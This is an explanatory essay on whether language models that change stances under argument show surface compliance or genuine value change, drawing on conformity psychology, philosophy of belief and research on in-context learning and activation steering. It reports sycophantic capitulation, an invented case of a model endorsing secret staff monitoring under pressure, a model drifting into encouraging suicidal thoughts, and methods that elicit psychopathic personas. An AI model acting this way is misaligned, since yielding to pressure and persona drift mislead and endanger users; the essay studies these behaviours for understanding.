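# Surface compliance and genuine value change in language models under conversational pressure

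## What happens when a user argues a model out of its position?

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, often change their stated opinions when users argue with them. The change is *surface compliance* if it affects only what the model says, and *genuine value change* if it also affects what the model does, in a way that fits its new stated view. The two can look identical in a transcript, but the difference matters because people increasingly use these systems to carry out tasks as well as answer questions.

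An invented conversation shows the difficulty. The owner of a small firm asks a model whether employers may secretly read their staff's private messages. The model opposes this because staff have not agreed to it and open rules would do much the same job. The owner replies that someone has leaked the firm's client list to a rival. The model sympathizes but holds its position. Over the next four messages, the owner argues that the computers belong to the firm, that honest staff lose nothing, that a warning would tip off the thief, and finally that any experienced manager would find the model's objection naive. The model then writes that it had given privacy too much weight and now agrees that secret monitoring is acceptable. The owner thanks it and asks for help planning a birthday dinner.

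The model has reversed its *stated stance*, the position it gives when asked directly. Its *operative dispositions*, meaning what it tends to do across situations, including those where nobody mentions the stance, may or may not have changed. The transcript doesn't show how the model would now draft a staff handbook, or whether the argument would affect a dinner plan at all.

Models often reverse their position when a user argues against it. In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) had pairs of models debate moral dilemmas and safety questions for ten rounds, and asked them the same question before and after. GPT-5 changed its stated answer in 54.7% of cases and Claude 4 Sonnet in 24.9%.

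### Weights, context and the assistant character

A language model computes how likely each possible next *token* is to follow a given text. A token may be a whole word or a piece of one. The model picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats. The calculation uses billions of numbers, called *weights*, which are fixed during training. The model's *context* is the text it works from at a given step, including the whole conversation so far.

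When a user sends a new message, the software passes the entire transcript through the same weights that produced the first reply. Geng and colleagues write a shift of belief as a move from p(y | x, ∅) to p(y | x, c), where x is a question, y an answer, ∅ an empty context and c the accumulated conversation. The weights are the same in both expressions, so c accounts for the whole difference. If the user repeats the original question in a fresh chat, the model starts from its original position, apart from some randomness in word choice. Some products carry over notes from earlier chats by copying them into the new context. A developer may also train a later model on old transcripts, but that happens separately, after the chat.

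The context usually begins before the user's first message, with a *system prompt* in which whoever deploys the model can give instructions about role, tone or task. *Large Language Models Exhibit Normative Conformity* (Bito, Nishimoto and colleagues, 2026) includes one from a voting experiment. It tells the model that it is in a meeting with 19 other people, that a majority vote will decide the matter, and that everyone will see how it voted. Changing one sentence makes the ballot secret. A system prompt can change a model's behaviour a lot, but it is text, like the owner's arguments, and does not affect conversations that don't include it.

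*Fine-tuning* does change the weights. A developer trains the model further on examples of the wanted behaviour, adjusting the weights to make that behaviour more likely. The change applies in every later conversation with that version of the model.

The assistant that the owner is arguing with is a product of such training. In the first and largest stage, pre-training, a model learns to predict text by all kinds of writers. *Post-training* then turns this predictor into an assistant. According to *The Assistant Axis* (2026), post-training may combine fine-tuning on curated conversations, reinforcement learning from a reward model (a second model that has learned to predict human ratings) and training against a written specification of conduct. According to *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), pre-training teaches the model to simulate many characters, and post-training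 elicits and refines one of them, the Assistant. Such a character, with its own traits and opinions, is called a *persona*. With Claude 3, Anthropic began deliberately training traits such as curiosity and open-mindedness into its assistant. An open-minded character ought to change its mind sometimes, so the reversal over secret monitoring is not in itself a malfunction. If the persona account is right, the argument may have persuaded the Assistant, or the model may have begun to write a slightly different character who agrees with the owner.

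Researchers can also look inside the model. As it processes text, each layer computes a long list of numbers, called *activations*, for every token. Unlike the weights, activations are computed anew for each text. A *linear probe* is a simple classifier that reads some property from them. To build one for truth, researchers run many true and false sentences through the model and record the activations h for each. They then find a list of numbers v and a constant b such that v·h + b tends to be positive for the true sentences and negative for the false ones, and they test the formula on sentences they had held back. If the probe passes this test, the property can be read from the activations, but the test doesn't show whether the model uses it.

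A model's activations can shift considerably within one chat. *The Assistant Axis* measures where replies fall along a direction computed as the average difference between the activations of the default Assistant and those of other roles. In one example, Llama 3.3 70B drifted away from the Assistant end of this direction while talking with a simulated user in emotional distress, and eventually encouraged suicidal thoughts. Holding the activations within a safe range reduced the effect. The weights stayed the same throughout, so a model's behavior can change in important ways without any change to its weights.

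### Pressure and sycophancy

*Conversational pressure* covers argument, insistence, disagreement and social influence in a conversation that push a model toward a view it did not start with. Their relative strength depends on how long the pressure lasts. *Talked Out of the Truth* (2026) tested five multimodal models (models that handle images as well as text) and found that appeals to authority were stronger than social pressure in a single message but weaker over several turns.

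*Sycophancy* is the tendency to agree with users regardless of the merits of their views. *FIGS* (2026), a test of sycophancy over many turns, traces the research to work by Perez and colleagues in 2023, which showed models adopting users' stated views on factual, political and subjective questions. Sharma and colleagues then linked this tendency to the judgments used in training, because human raters, and the models that learn to imitate them, reward agreement. *Institutional AI* (2026) explains that if a developer tunes a model to maximise approval, and agreeing wins more approval than disagreeing, the model gradually becomes more agreeable. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) compared models by release date and found that all of them gave users more supporting than opposing considerations, with no significant trend in either direction since 2024.

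Surface compliance differs from sycophancy in that it concerns how much of a model's behavior changes when it agrees, rather than why it agrees. A model might give in just to be agreeable and then act on its new view for the rest of the conversation. It might also respond to a good argument but change only its answer.

The owner's messages also mix reasons with pressure. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) defines "stance instability under pressure" as reversing a correct or well-reasoned position because the user pushed back, without new information, arguments or context. The claim that a warning would tip off the thief is an argument that a reasonable adviser might give some weight, but the claim that any experienced manager would disagree adds very little. *FIGS* distinguishes acknowledging a user's concern from endorsing the user's claim, so the model's early sympathy over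 the stolen client list was not a concession.

### Conformity and conviction in people

Psychologists have faced the same problem with human subjects. In early studies, people readily shifted their opinions after hearing what experts or majorities thought. Asch (1955), in *Opinions and Social Pressure*, was suspicious of these results and asked whether the subjects had really changed their minds or whether the experimenters' victories were "scored only on paper".

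In Asch's own experiment, groups of seven to nine students compared the lengths of lines aloud, a task with an obvious answer. All but one student in each group worked for the experimenter, and these confederates unanimously gave a wrong answer on 12 of 18 trials. People judging such lines alone err less than 1% of the time. The 123 real subjects went along with the majority in 36.8% of their selections, though about a quarter of them never did.

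The interviews afterwards are more relevant to models than the percentages are. Some subjects who yielded had concluded that the group was right, while others yielded so as not to spoil the experimenter's results. Some of those who held out had also come to believe that the majority was correct, but they kept dissenting because they felt obliged to report what they saw. The recorded answers alone could not have shown what subjects believed. The number of opponents also mattered, as subjects who faced only one erred just 3.6% of the time. Models often give way to one user, although a contested opinion is much easier to sway than a judgment about the length of a line. *Human-like Social Compliance in Large Language Models* (2026) treats yielding to one user and conforming to a group as the same phenomenon, and describes group conformity as sycophancy scaled up.

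In *A Study of Normative and Informational Social Influences upon Individual Judgment*, also from 1955, Deutsch and Gerard argued that two kinds of influence were at work in Asch's experiment. *Normative* influence leads people to conform to others' expectations, and *informational* influence leads them to accept what others say as evidence about reality. To separate the two, they varied Asch's set-up. Subjects who sat face to face with the group made an average of 7.08 errors in the direction of the majority over two series of 18 judgments. Subjects who sat behind partitions and answered by pressing buttons made 5.92. Errors rose to 12.47 when the experimenters promised theatre tickets to the most accurate groups, which gave subjects a stake in one another's performance, even though the answers were still anonymous and the prize was for accuracy. Subjects behind partitions still made more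 errors than people judging alone, which Deutsch and Gerard attributed to informational influence.

In *Attitude Change as a Function of Response Restriction* (1953), Herbert Kelman studied what remains of a person's influence once that person has gone. Seventh-grade pupils heard a talk about comic books that went against their opinions, then wrote essays giving their own views. Some were sure of a reward for agreeing with the speaker, while others had only a small chance of one. A different adult measured the pupils' attitudes before the talk and again about a week later, without mentioning the essays. Pupils who were sure of a reward agreed most in their essays, but those with only a small chance of one changed their attitudes most.

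Kelman soon found the contrast between public conformity and private acceptance too coarse. Religious converts and victims of "brainwashing" clearly held their new beliefs, but those beliefs depended on continued outside support. Kelman (1958) therefore distinguished three processes in *Compliance, identification, and internalization*. In *compliance*, a person accepts influence to gain approval or reward, or to avoid disapproval or punishment. In *identification*, they accept it to maintain a relationship or take on a role that is part of who they are. In *internalization*, they accept it because the new behaviour fits their own values.

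The change produced by each process should appear under different conditions. Kelman's later account, *Interests, Relationships, Identities* (2006), describes a test of this. Black college freshmen heard one of four recorded interviews about the Supreme Court's 1954 decision on school segregation, in which the speaker was presented as powerful, attractive, credible or none of these. Each student then filled in three questionnaires: one that the speaker would see, one that the speaker would not see but that reminded students of the speaker, and one that did neither. Students who heard the powerful speaker showed the new attitude only on the first questionnaire, those who heard the attractive speaker showed it on the first two, and those who heard the credible speaker showed it on all three.

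### Applying Kelman's scheme to a model

Kelman's conditions translate into tests of a model more easily than Kelman's motives do.

| Process | When the change shows in a person | Nearest test on a model |
|---|---|---|
| Compliance | When the influencing person can observe it | Vary whether the prompt presents the answer as visible to the user |
| Identification | When the relationship or role is in mind | Vary how prominent the argument or the role is in the context |
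| Internalization | Whenever the underlying values bear on the matter | Set tasks where the new value matters and nobody mentions it |

Models have one advantage over human subjects, which is that researchers can repeat a question without the model remembering earlier attempts. In *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models*, Rajasekaran and Vasileiou (2026) asked a model the same question a hundred times, each in a new chat.

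It is hard to vary whether a model is observed, because an experimenter can only write in the prompt that nobody will see the answer. Deutsch and Gerard had a similar problem. Many of their subjects did not realise that their answers were anonymous, which probably weakened the contrast between the public and anonymous conditions. If a model gives the same answer in "public" and in "private", it may hold the view, or the assurance of privacy may have had no effect.

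Removing the influencing person entirely is a less informative test for a model than it was for Kelman's students. The students still remembered whatever they had absorbed when they answered the third questionnaire, but the business owner's model has no memory outside the chat. A fresh chat removes both the owner and the entire effect of the argument, so the model would return to its original stance whether it had merely complied or had internalized the argument. The nearest substitute is to keep the transcript and change the subject, as the owner does with the birthday dinner. The argument is then no longer the topic but is still in the context, so it is only partly absent.

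The motives depend more heavily on there being a lasting person. Compliance requires someone who wants approval now and expects to benefit from it. A model receives no reward during a chat, but earlier rewards in training left a habit in its weights. Rajasekaran and Vasileiou hold that social pressure has no meaningful counterpart in a model, while Bito and colleagues found that four of their six models conformed more when the ballot was public. Both can be right, because a model can respond to a description of being watched without caring who is watching. Identification, in the form of a lasting relationship that defines the person, has no obvious counterpart in a single chat, though Kelman's other form, taking on someone else's role, is close to what the persona account describes. Internalization requires a value system for the new attitude to join. The character that post-training leaves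 in the weights is the natural candidate, but whether it counts as a value system is as much a philosophical question as an experimental one.

For these reasons, surface compliance in models refers to a pattern of behaviour, whatever the motive. It is also broader than Kelman's compliance. Suppose the owner's model writes a handbook that permits secret monitoring, even when the prompt describes the draft as private, but drops that view as soon as the conversation gives it a different role. Surface compliance is the wrong description here, because the model's conduct has changed along with its words. But the new view still depends on outside support, which makes it closest to what Kelman calls identification.

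## What could genuine value change mean when the weights do not change?

The owner's argument for secret monitoring does not change the model's weights. Whether it can still change the model's values depends on what a value is, and there are four main answers. On the *weights account*, values lie in the weights, so no conversation can change them. On the *dispositional account*, a value is a pattern of tendencies to act, so a conversation that changes the pattern changes the value. On the *character account*, the model plays characters, and a conversation can change only the character. On the *representational account*, a value has changed only if the model's internal representation of the matter has changed.

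### What a user is talking to

The accounts disagree partly because they are about different things. Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, asks which entity a user is talking to in a chat. Beckmann and Butlin (2026), in *Where is the Mind?*, set out the candidates. The *model* is the abstract function defined by the architecture and weights. A *physical instance* is a piece of hardware running that function. A *virtual instance* is the model running on one conversation, on whatever hardware. A *thread* is a series of virtual instances, each taking over the conversation's context from the one before.

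Chalmers rejects the model as a candidate, partly because a model does not change over time, whereas an instance changes during a conversation. A model also behaves too differently across contexts for a single set of beliefs and desires to describe it. Chalmers rejects hardware too, because a provider may process one message in New York and the next in Texas, and one processor may serve many users at once. He settles on the thread. Beckmann and Butlin prefer the virtual instance, but the two views differ only when a product switches models in the middle of a chat. If the owner talks to one model throughout, both views imply that the thing addressed lasts as long as the conversation and can change within it. In a comment on a post by the Substack writer pauldfr, the philosopher Simon Goldstein suspects that much talk of role play comes from looking for one set of beliefs and desires for the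 whole model, when each conversation should have its own.

Jonathan Birch, another philosopher, thinks that nothing lasts even that long. Birch considers the transcript and similar weights that successive steps of a conversation share too little to make a continuing individual. Beckmann and Butlin reply that a model also stores intermediate results for every token and uses them to produce later ones. In Llama 3 70B, the prediction after 100 tokens draws on 64,000 links to these results (8 attention heads × 80 layers × 100 earlier positions), each carrying 128 numbers. Their reply shows that a running model uses much more than text. But, as they point out, the same weights will rebuild essentially the same stored results from the transcript. Whatever the owner's argument did to the model can therefore be recovered from the text of the chat.

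### Values in the weights

According to the weights account, a model's values can't change during a conversation, because its weights already determine how it responds to every possible context. The weights work like a table with one row for each text the model might receive, and the owner's messages select a row without altering the table. Before the conversation began, the model was already disposed to approve of secret monitoring after reading those messages, so its values haven't changed when it does. On this account, testing for value change means comparing two sets of weights, or their behaviour in identical contexts, and only further training could produce a positive result.

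But the same reasoning applies to knowledge. Suppose the owner pastes in a memo announcing that the Leeds office closes on Friday, then asks for next week's delivery plan. The model schedules no deliveries to Leeds and warns that a parcel already on its way will need redirecting. In any ordinary sense, it now knows that the office is closing. Yet its weights have not changed, and the table always contained the row for this memo followed by this request. If unchanged weights imply that the model's values have not changed, they also imply that it has learned nothing from the memo.

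A defender could accept this and say that the model merely has access to the information, like a person holding a note. A better reply is that values, unlike knowledge, can't be brief, because nobody values honesty for only twenty minutes. That reply has some force, but it changes the criterion from where a value is stored to how long it lasts, which is a matter of degree. The table argument would also imply that people's values never change, since someone could in principle list how a newborn would respond to every possible life, and no experience would alter that list.

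The weights account is right about one important difference, which is that a persuaded person takes the new value into the next conversation, while the model's new stance stays in one chat. But the weights probably do not contain a single set of values that a conversation could leave unchanged. Beckmann and Butlin describe a trained model as having a large repertoire of ways of reasoning, some of them contradictory, and the context determines which ones it uses.

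### Why a fresh chat proves nothing

Asking the model about secret monitoring again in a new chat can't show whether its values genuinely changed in the first chat. The model will oppose the monitoring, as it did at the start of the first chat, but only because the new chat doesn't include the argument.

The model's answers before the argument and in a new chat afterwards come from the same distribution, written p(y | x, ∅) in the notation of Geng and colleagues. If the model opposed secret monitoring in 95 of 100 fresh chats before the argument, it will do so in about 95 of 100 fresh chats afterwards, whatever happened during the argument.

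Evidence favours one hypothesis over another only if it is more probable on one than on the other. Let R be the return to the original answers. With fixed weights,

P(R | surface compliance) = P(R | genuine change within the conversation) ≈ 1,

so R favours neither. A human comparison would be someone who comes round to a view over dinner and then loses all memory of the evening. If they give their old opinion the next morning, it doesn't follow that they were only being polite at dinner.

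Fresh chats show how often a model gives each answer without the argument, which an experimenter needs to know before claiming that the argument changed anything.

### Values as dispositions

The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel has developed the dispositional account over two decades. *A Phenomenal, Dispositional Account of Belief* identifies a belief with a set of tendencies to act and to have certain experiences. *A Dispositional Approach to Attitudes* (Schwitzgebel, 2012) extends the idea to every attitude, including valuing. Having an attitude mainly means matching, closely enough, the tendencies that ordinary people regard as characteristic of it. Valuing one's marriage is partly a matter of saying so, but much more a matter of giving time to working through tensions, being willing to compromise a career, and feeling alarm when a spouse's attitude seems to change. These tendencies hold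 only when other things are equal, so an uncharitable remark in a foul mood counts for little.

On this account, the mechanism that produces the pattern doesn't matter. Schwitzgebel imagines aliens who gladly trade two ounces of gold for one of molybdenum, plan how to get more of it, and feel pleasure when they succeed. People who knew nothing about the aliens' biology would naturally say that the aliens value molybdenum over gold.

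Daniel Dennett's *interpretationist* account reaches a similar conclusion. It holds that a system has beliefs and desires if people can reliably predict its behaviour by treating it as a rational agent that has them. In *Real Patterns*, Dennett compares beliefs to centres of gravity. He notes that some critics objected because centres of gravity are obviously useful fictions, and others because they are obviously real. Nobody can find a centre of gravity by taking an object apart, but predictions that rely on it are good ones. For Dennett, attributing a belief likewise means picking out a pattern in what someone does.

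On this account, a conversation can change a model's value. Geng and colleagues write the behavioural version of their formula as p(a | x, ∅) → p(a | x, c), where x is a request and a is an action, such as choosing a vegan restaurant. But a shift on a single request is much too little to establish a change in value, because a new value v bears on a large set of situations, many of which never mention it. A genuine change would move the model's actions in the direction expected from v across most of that set, and leave them roughly alone where v is irrelevant. This suggests testing for genuine change by presenting many such situations with and without the conversation in the context and comparing the results.

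Schwitzgebel's full account of belief also includes conscious experiences such as surprise and inner speech, so a system without any could at best be a borderline believer. *Superficialism about Belief, and How We Will Decide That Robots "Believe"* avoids the question of machine consciousness by proposing a second term, "belief" with an asterisk, for the behavioural part alone. A language model has this kind of belief that cobalt comes two places after manganese in the periodic table if it consistently says so when asked and often relies on that fact when it is relevant. Chalmers speaks of "quasi-beliefs" and "quasi-desires" for much the same reason. We can likewise ask whether a model has the behavioural part of a value while leaving open whether it experiences anything.

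The main difficulty is that dispositions are easy to change. If a model is told to "reply only in French", the instruction changes everything it writes afterward, but we wouldn't conclude that the model has come to value French.

### Acting on a value and obeying an instruction

Suppose the owner's model drafts a staff handbook that permits secret monitoring. This doesn't show that the model holds the new value, because the handbook has at least three possible explanations. The model may now give privacy less weight. It may give privacy as much weight as before but believe the owner's claim that a warning would tip off the thief. Or its view may be unchanged, and it is writing what the client evidently wants.

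We can't decide between these from one action, because actions come from beliefs and desires together. As *AI Wellbeing* (2025) explains, many dispositionalists hold that nobody can specify the tendencies that make up a belief without mentioning desires, or the reverse. An interpreter has to fit both together to all of a system's behaviour. The desire to help the client existed before the argument, and that desire and a belief about what the owner wants are enough to explain the handbook.

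Two more tests can help separate the explanations. In the first, the owner says, "I was playing devil's advocate, so write whatever policy you think best." A model that was following a perceived instruction should return to its old policy, while one whose values had changed should keep the new one. In the second, the model is asked about a firm with no leak and no thief. If it had merely accepted the owner's facts, it should object to secret monitoring again. Neither test is perfect. For example, an eager-to-please model may take the owner's message in the first test as a hint that the owner wanted the old answer.

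Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, tried something similar with Google's Gemini. Some of their prompts came from MASK, an honesty test that gives models fictional roles, such as a secret agent guarding documents under the White House. When they followed up with "You can stop roleplaying now. Can you tell me about yourself?", Gemini almost always identified itself correctly. A prompt telling Gemini that it was Qwen, a rival model, was far harder to undo. Smith and colleagues conclude that this prompt had changed what Gemini believed about itself. They rejected the explanation that Gemini was just obeying its system prompt, because the effect of "Pretend you are Qwen" was easier to undo.

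The contrast suggests that a model can treat a pretence differently from information it has accepted. It is weaker evidence that the model isn't just obeying the prompt, because "You are Qwen" doesn't mention a role, so permission to stop role-playing may not cancel it. The contrast also concerns a fact about identity, not a value. Testing a value would require a different kind of release, such as the owner's offer to let the model write whatever policy it thinks best.

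### The character account

Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023) argue in *Role-Play with Large Language Models* that the system behind a chatbot has no beliefs, goals or values of its own to change. They call this system, the language model together with the procedure that picks its words, a *simulator*. It can produce endless characters who appear to have beliefs and goals. An opening prompt sketches a character, and the conversation then extends the sketch or overwrites parts of it. On this account, the owner's messages made the transcript resemble one in which an adviser is persuaded, and the model continued it that way without being persuaded of anything itself.

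Shanahan and colleagues' best argument uses the game of 20 questions. A chatbot told to think of an object will answer yes-or-no questions consistently. But if the player gives up, asks for the object, and then regenerates the reply, the chatbot will sometimes name a different object that also fits all the answers, because it had never settled on one. They think the chatbot doesn't settle on a character either, and instead maintains a range of characters that fit the conversation so far.

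This implies a test for the owner's chat. An experimenter could regenerate the model's reply to the last argument many times and see how much the replies vary. If some defend secret monitoring because the firm owns the computers, others because of the thief, and a few go back to objecting, then the argument has shifted the odds among several characters, but the model has not settled on a view. Models have changed in two ways since the 2023 paper, however. The paper was about base models, which lack the post-training that favours a single assistant character. It also noted that a chatbot could commit itself to an object by writing it down in a hidden monologue, and many current models do reason in text before they reply.

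*Role-Play with Large Language Models* also concedes that the difference between playing an agent and being one "starts to look a little moot" once the system can affect the world, for instance by sending email. A handbook that permits secret monitoring affects staff in the same way whether its author is sincere or role-playing. *Simulacra as Conscious Exotica* (2024) likewise finds little difference between role play and authenticity in one narrow context, but still regards a chatbot's stated desire for self-preservation as "mere" role play.

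Saying that only the character has changed implies that someone else has stayed the same. In *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations*, Keeling and Street (2026) examine this with a game of Dungeons and Dragons, in which Roberta plays a ruthless queen and Callum a bard. Assuming that only Roberta and Callum have minds predicts the game as well as assuming that the queen has one too. It also requires fewer minds and still works when a player breaks character, so the queen has no mind of her own. Keeling and Street find nobody like Roberta behind a chatbot's character. They cite evidence that outside the dialogue format, post-trained models behave much like plain text predictors, with no coherent psychology. If anything in the conversation has a mind, it is the character, and the character can change. For example, a user who scolds it early on for being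 condescending may make it quick to apologise later.

Keeling and Street claim only that this is plausible, and they assume Dennett's criterion without defending it. Still, anyone who uses the character account to dismiss the owner's success needs to identify the performer whose values stayed the same.

It is harder for the character account to say whether one character has changed its mind or another has replaced it. Beckmann and Butlin discuss conversations that lead a model from its helpful assistant persona into one with quite different values. On the virtual instance view, this is one mind whose character has changed, much as people regarded the railway worker Phineas Gage as the same person after an iron rod went through his brain and transformed his personality. On what they call the *instance-persona* view, a new mind has begun. They admit that this is awkward, because the new mind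 would begin with access to everything the previous one had been thinking. A changed opinion about office monitoring is a much smaller change, closer to the fluctuations within a persona that they compare to moods. Unless other traits change too, the simplest description is that the Assistant now takes a different view.

### The representational account

Critics of Schwitzgebel want to know what produces the pattern of behaviour. Moore (2023), in *Why beliefs are not dispositional stereotypes*, contrasts Schwitzgebel's account with *representationalism*, which identifies a belief with an internal feature that causes the pattern. Representationalism is attractive for studying models because two models may behave alike in every test so far, one because it was convinced and the other to please, and then act differently in an untested situation. An experimenter who could read the relevant representation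 before and after the argument could tell them apart without waiting for that situation. Goldstein and Levinstein (2024), in *does chatgpt have a mind?*, look for both internal representations and dispositions to act.

Schwitzgebel argues against this view with an imaginary woman named Andi. A future brain scanner finds the sentence "giraffes are born six feet tall" stored in her head. But she says that newborn giraffes are about three feet tall, assumes a six-foot giraffe in a picture is older, and is surprised when a zookeeper corrects her. It would be odd to insist that she believed the stored sentence all along.

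A further difficulty for the account is that a language model's answer cannot change without some internal change. With the weights fixed, a conversation can affect the next word only through the activations, so the activations change even when the model gives a new answer just to end the argument. The account therefore needs a criterion for which representation matters, because "secret monitoring is acceptable" and "this user wants me to call it acceptable" could both alter the reply. It also needs a standard for when a representation counts as a belief or value at all.

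The meaning of a representation may also depend on the character the model is playing. Beckmann and Butlin report work by Gilg and colleagues on a direction in a model's activations that tracks how much the model likes a task. With the default assistant, the reading was high for creative writing and low for writing a phishing email. When the model took on an "evil" persona, the reading for phishing was high. An experimenter who reads such a signal may therefore learn what the current character prefers, but not whether anything deeper has changed.

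There is some evidence that a model's internal states affect its behaviour separately from the text of the conversation. Beckmann and Butlin gave Qwen 3 32B a conversation that had led the model to talk as if it were conscious. Without changing the text, they altered the stored activations at the model's own earlier words, moving them roughly 15% along the direction that separates the Assistant from other roles. Asked "who are you?" ten times, the model called itself a "ghost in the machine" every time with the original activations, and a "language model" every time with the altered ones. This is a preliminary result about self-description in a single model, but it shows that the same transcript can lead to different behaviour when the stored activations differ. Researchers testing the representational account therefore have at least something to look for.

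### Beliefs and values

Most research on persuading models concerns factual claims, and it is only a partial guide to values. A belief, such as "employers lose client lists to dishonest staff", is supposed to fit the world, so someone who finds that it doesn't should revise it. A value, such as "privacy matters more than catching every thief", gives its holder a reason to change the world instead.

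Evidence about a model's factual beliefs transfers imperfectly to its values. An experimenter can check a factual answer against the truth and train a linear probe on sentences that everyone agrees are true or false, but there is no agreed list of correct values. A model's training text also repeats well-established facts many times but contains conflicting views on moral questions, so a model that holds firm on the boiling point of water may give way easily on privacy. Statements are also weaker evidence of values than of factual beliefs. Saying that Paris is the capital of France is good evidence that one believes it, but saying that one values one's marriage shows rather little until there is something to give up for it.

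A model's moral verdict may also change because its factual beliefs have changed, rather than its values. Much of what the owner said concerned matters of fact, including the leak and the danger of warning the thief. A model that accepted these claims could approve of secret monitoring in this firm while valuing privacy as much as before. To detect a change in the value itself, an experimenter has to keep the facts the same or choose cases where the disputed facts don't affect the verdict.

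Research on beliefs shows how widely information in the context can affect a model's reasoning. If a model can't reason from a fact it accepted ten messages ago, we have little reason to expect it to act on a value it adopted at the same point. Success at reasoning from the fact is less reliable evidence that the model would act on the value, since a model may competently draw conclusions from a new premise without giving it any weight in its choices.

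### Seven graded criteria

People often fall between having an attitude and lacking it. *Acting Contrary to Our Professed Beliefs* (Schwitzgebel, 2008) discusses someone who sincerely affirms that all races are intellectually equal but often acts and reacts as though they were not, and argues that this person is between believing this and not believing it. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (Sturgeon, Africa and Black, 2026) describes similar gradations in models that have taken on historical characters. A model may say a sentence, defend it against follow-up questions, use it in reasoning, and represent it internally as true, or do only some of these.

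Under conversational pressure, genuine value change needs to meet three more criteria: the model acts on the stance, carries it over to other tasks, and keeps it once the pressure stops. For every criterion, an experiment needs to rule out a simpler explanation of why the model meets it.

| Criterion | What the model does | Cheaper explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Saying | Gives the new stance when asked directly, however the question is worded | It is agreeing with the user |
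| Defending | Upholds the stance against objections | It is staying consistent with its earlier replies |
| Reasoning from | Uses the stance as a premise for conclusions nobody has mentioned | It is working out what would follow if the stance were right |
| Acting on | Makes choices that fit the stance in tasks on the same subject | It is following a perceived instruction |
| Carrying over | Shows an effect of the stance in a later, unrelated task | Any long conversation would have had that effect |
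| Persisting | Keeps the stance after the pressure stops, with the conversation still in its context | It is repeating what the transcript already contains |
| Being represented | Has an internal representation that changes to match the stance and helps produce the behaviour | It is representing what the user, or a character, thinks |

The criteria have no order in which meeting one implies meeting those before it. Geng and colleagues found that models' stated beliefs and their actions often shifted by different amounts, and that actions sometimes shifted more. Sturgeon and colleagues warn that behaviour and probes can each mislead when taken alone. Tests of whether a change carries over to other tasks need particular care, because a value should affect only the tasks it bears on. If the owner's model now suggests seating the dinner guests where the host can overhear them, the argument may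 have changed something general, but if it only writes a shorter menu, the length of the chat is the more likely cause.

How much each criterion counts depends on the account. On the weights account, a model could meet all seven within a conversation without any change in its values. On the representational account, the first six are only indirect evidence for the seventh. On the dispositional account, behaviour is what matters. A model that states and defends its new view of monitoring but drafts the same handbook as before is an in-between case, like the person who professes equality but doesn't practise it.

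## How can text in a conversation change what a model is disposed to do?

To predict the next word well, a language model has to identify what kind of text it is reading. Different words follow "the defendant" in a court report than in a detective novel, and the same weights have to handle both. According to the best-developed explanation of how a conversation changes behaviour, the model uses this ability to infer from the owner's messages about secret monitoring what kind of conversation this is and what kind of adviser is taking part.

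### Inferring the task from the text

Research on *in-context learning* explains how text in a conversation can change what a model is disposed to do. In-context learning is a model's ability to pick up a task from examples in its prompt while its weights stay fixed. *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a prompt that says Albert Einstein was German and Mahatma Gandhi was Indian, then ends with "Marie Curie was". GPT-3's most likely continuation is "Polish", although "a physicist" would be just as true.

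Nobody trained GPT-3 explicitly to learn from lists of examples. Xie and colleagues trace the ability to pre-training documents, which tend to stick to one subject and format. A model that infers early on that it is reading a short biography will predict the rest of it better. They call the hidden property that shapes a document its *latent concept*, and write the model's prediction as

p(output | prompt) = ∫ p(output | concept, prompt) p(concept | prompt) d(concept).

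In effect, the model averages the predictions of all the concepts it has learned, giving the most weight to those that best fit the prompt. The weights shift quickly as examples accumulate. If each example is half as probable under a wrong concept as under the right one, ten examples reduce the wrong concept's relative weight by a factor of 1,024.

Xie and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, a model trained on documents generated by hidden Markov models can learn from the text in its context. Hidden Markov models are simple processes that step through a series of unseen states. Small networks trained on such documents did learn in context. These results show how the ability could arise, but not that large chatbots update in the same way.

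### Evidence, priors and steering

Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, applied the idea to larger models and to character. They consider two hypotheses: c, that the model is speaking as a certain persona, and c′, that it is not. Given a context x, Bayes' rule implies that

log [p(c | x) / p(c′ | x)] = log [p(c) / p(c′)] + log [p(x | c) / p(x | c′)].

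The left-hand side is the *log-odds* of the persona, which is zero when the two hypotheses are equally probable and negative when the persona is less probable. The first term on the right is the *prior*, the model's inclination before it reads the context. The other term is the evidence, or how much better the persona explains the context than its absence does. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) converts log-odds into a probability. Its graph is a *sigmoid*, an S-shaped curve that is nearly flat at both ends and steep in the middle, so the same message could have almost no effect early in a conversation and a large effect later.

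Researchers can also shift a model's behaviour without changing the text. In *activation steering*, they run the model on two contrasting sets of prompts, average the activations for each set, and subtract one average from the other. They then add some multiple m of this difference to the activations at one layer while the model processes a new text, which pushes its behaviour towards the first set. Bigelow and colleagues combine context and steering in one formula:

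log-odds = a·m + b + γN^(1−α).

N is the number of persona examples in the context, b is the prior log-odds, γ is the evidence strength, and a is the steering strength. Because α is between 0 and 1, each further example adds less than the one before.

They describe steering as a change to the prior because it shifts the log-odds by the same amount whatever the text contains. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026) derives a similar shift from a simplified mathematical model, in which steering multiplies each token's probability by an exponential factor. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) uses the same division between prompts and steering to shape what a model learns from its training data. The division is partly a matter of labelling, though, because the formula adds its terms together. A good fit therefore can't show that steering changes a prior rather than supplying a fixed amount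 of extra evidence.

Bigelow and colleagues tested the formula on five personas that models normally resist: psychopathy, Machiavellianism, narcissism, moral nihilism and the belief that life has no meaning. The context contained up to 128 exchanges in which a user asked whether the model would say a certain statement, and the assistant answered yes or no to fit the persona. The model then answered a new question of the same kind.

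Llama 3.1 8B followed the predicted curve closely, with an average correlation of 0.98 between predicted and observed probabilities across the five personas. The formula predicted the number of examples at which behaviour flipped almost as well (0.97). Steering towards a persona reduced the number of examples needed, and steering away increased it. Correlations were similar for Qwen 2.5 7B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 70B. Llama 3.1 70B began to match the personas after only a few examples. The fit was weaker (0.87) for traits that models show readily, such as an interest in science.

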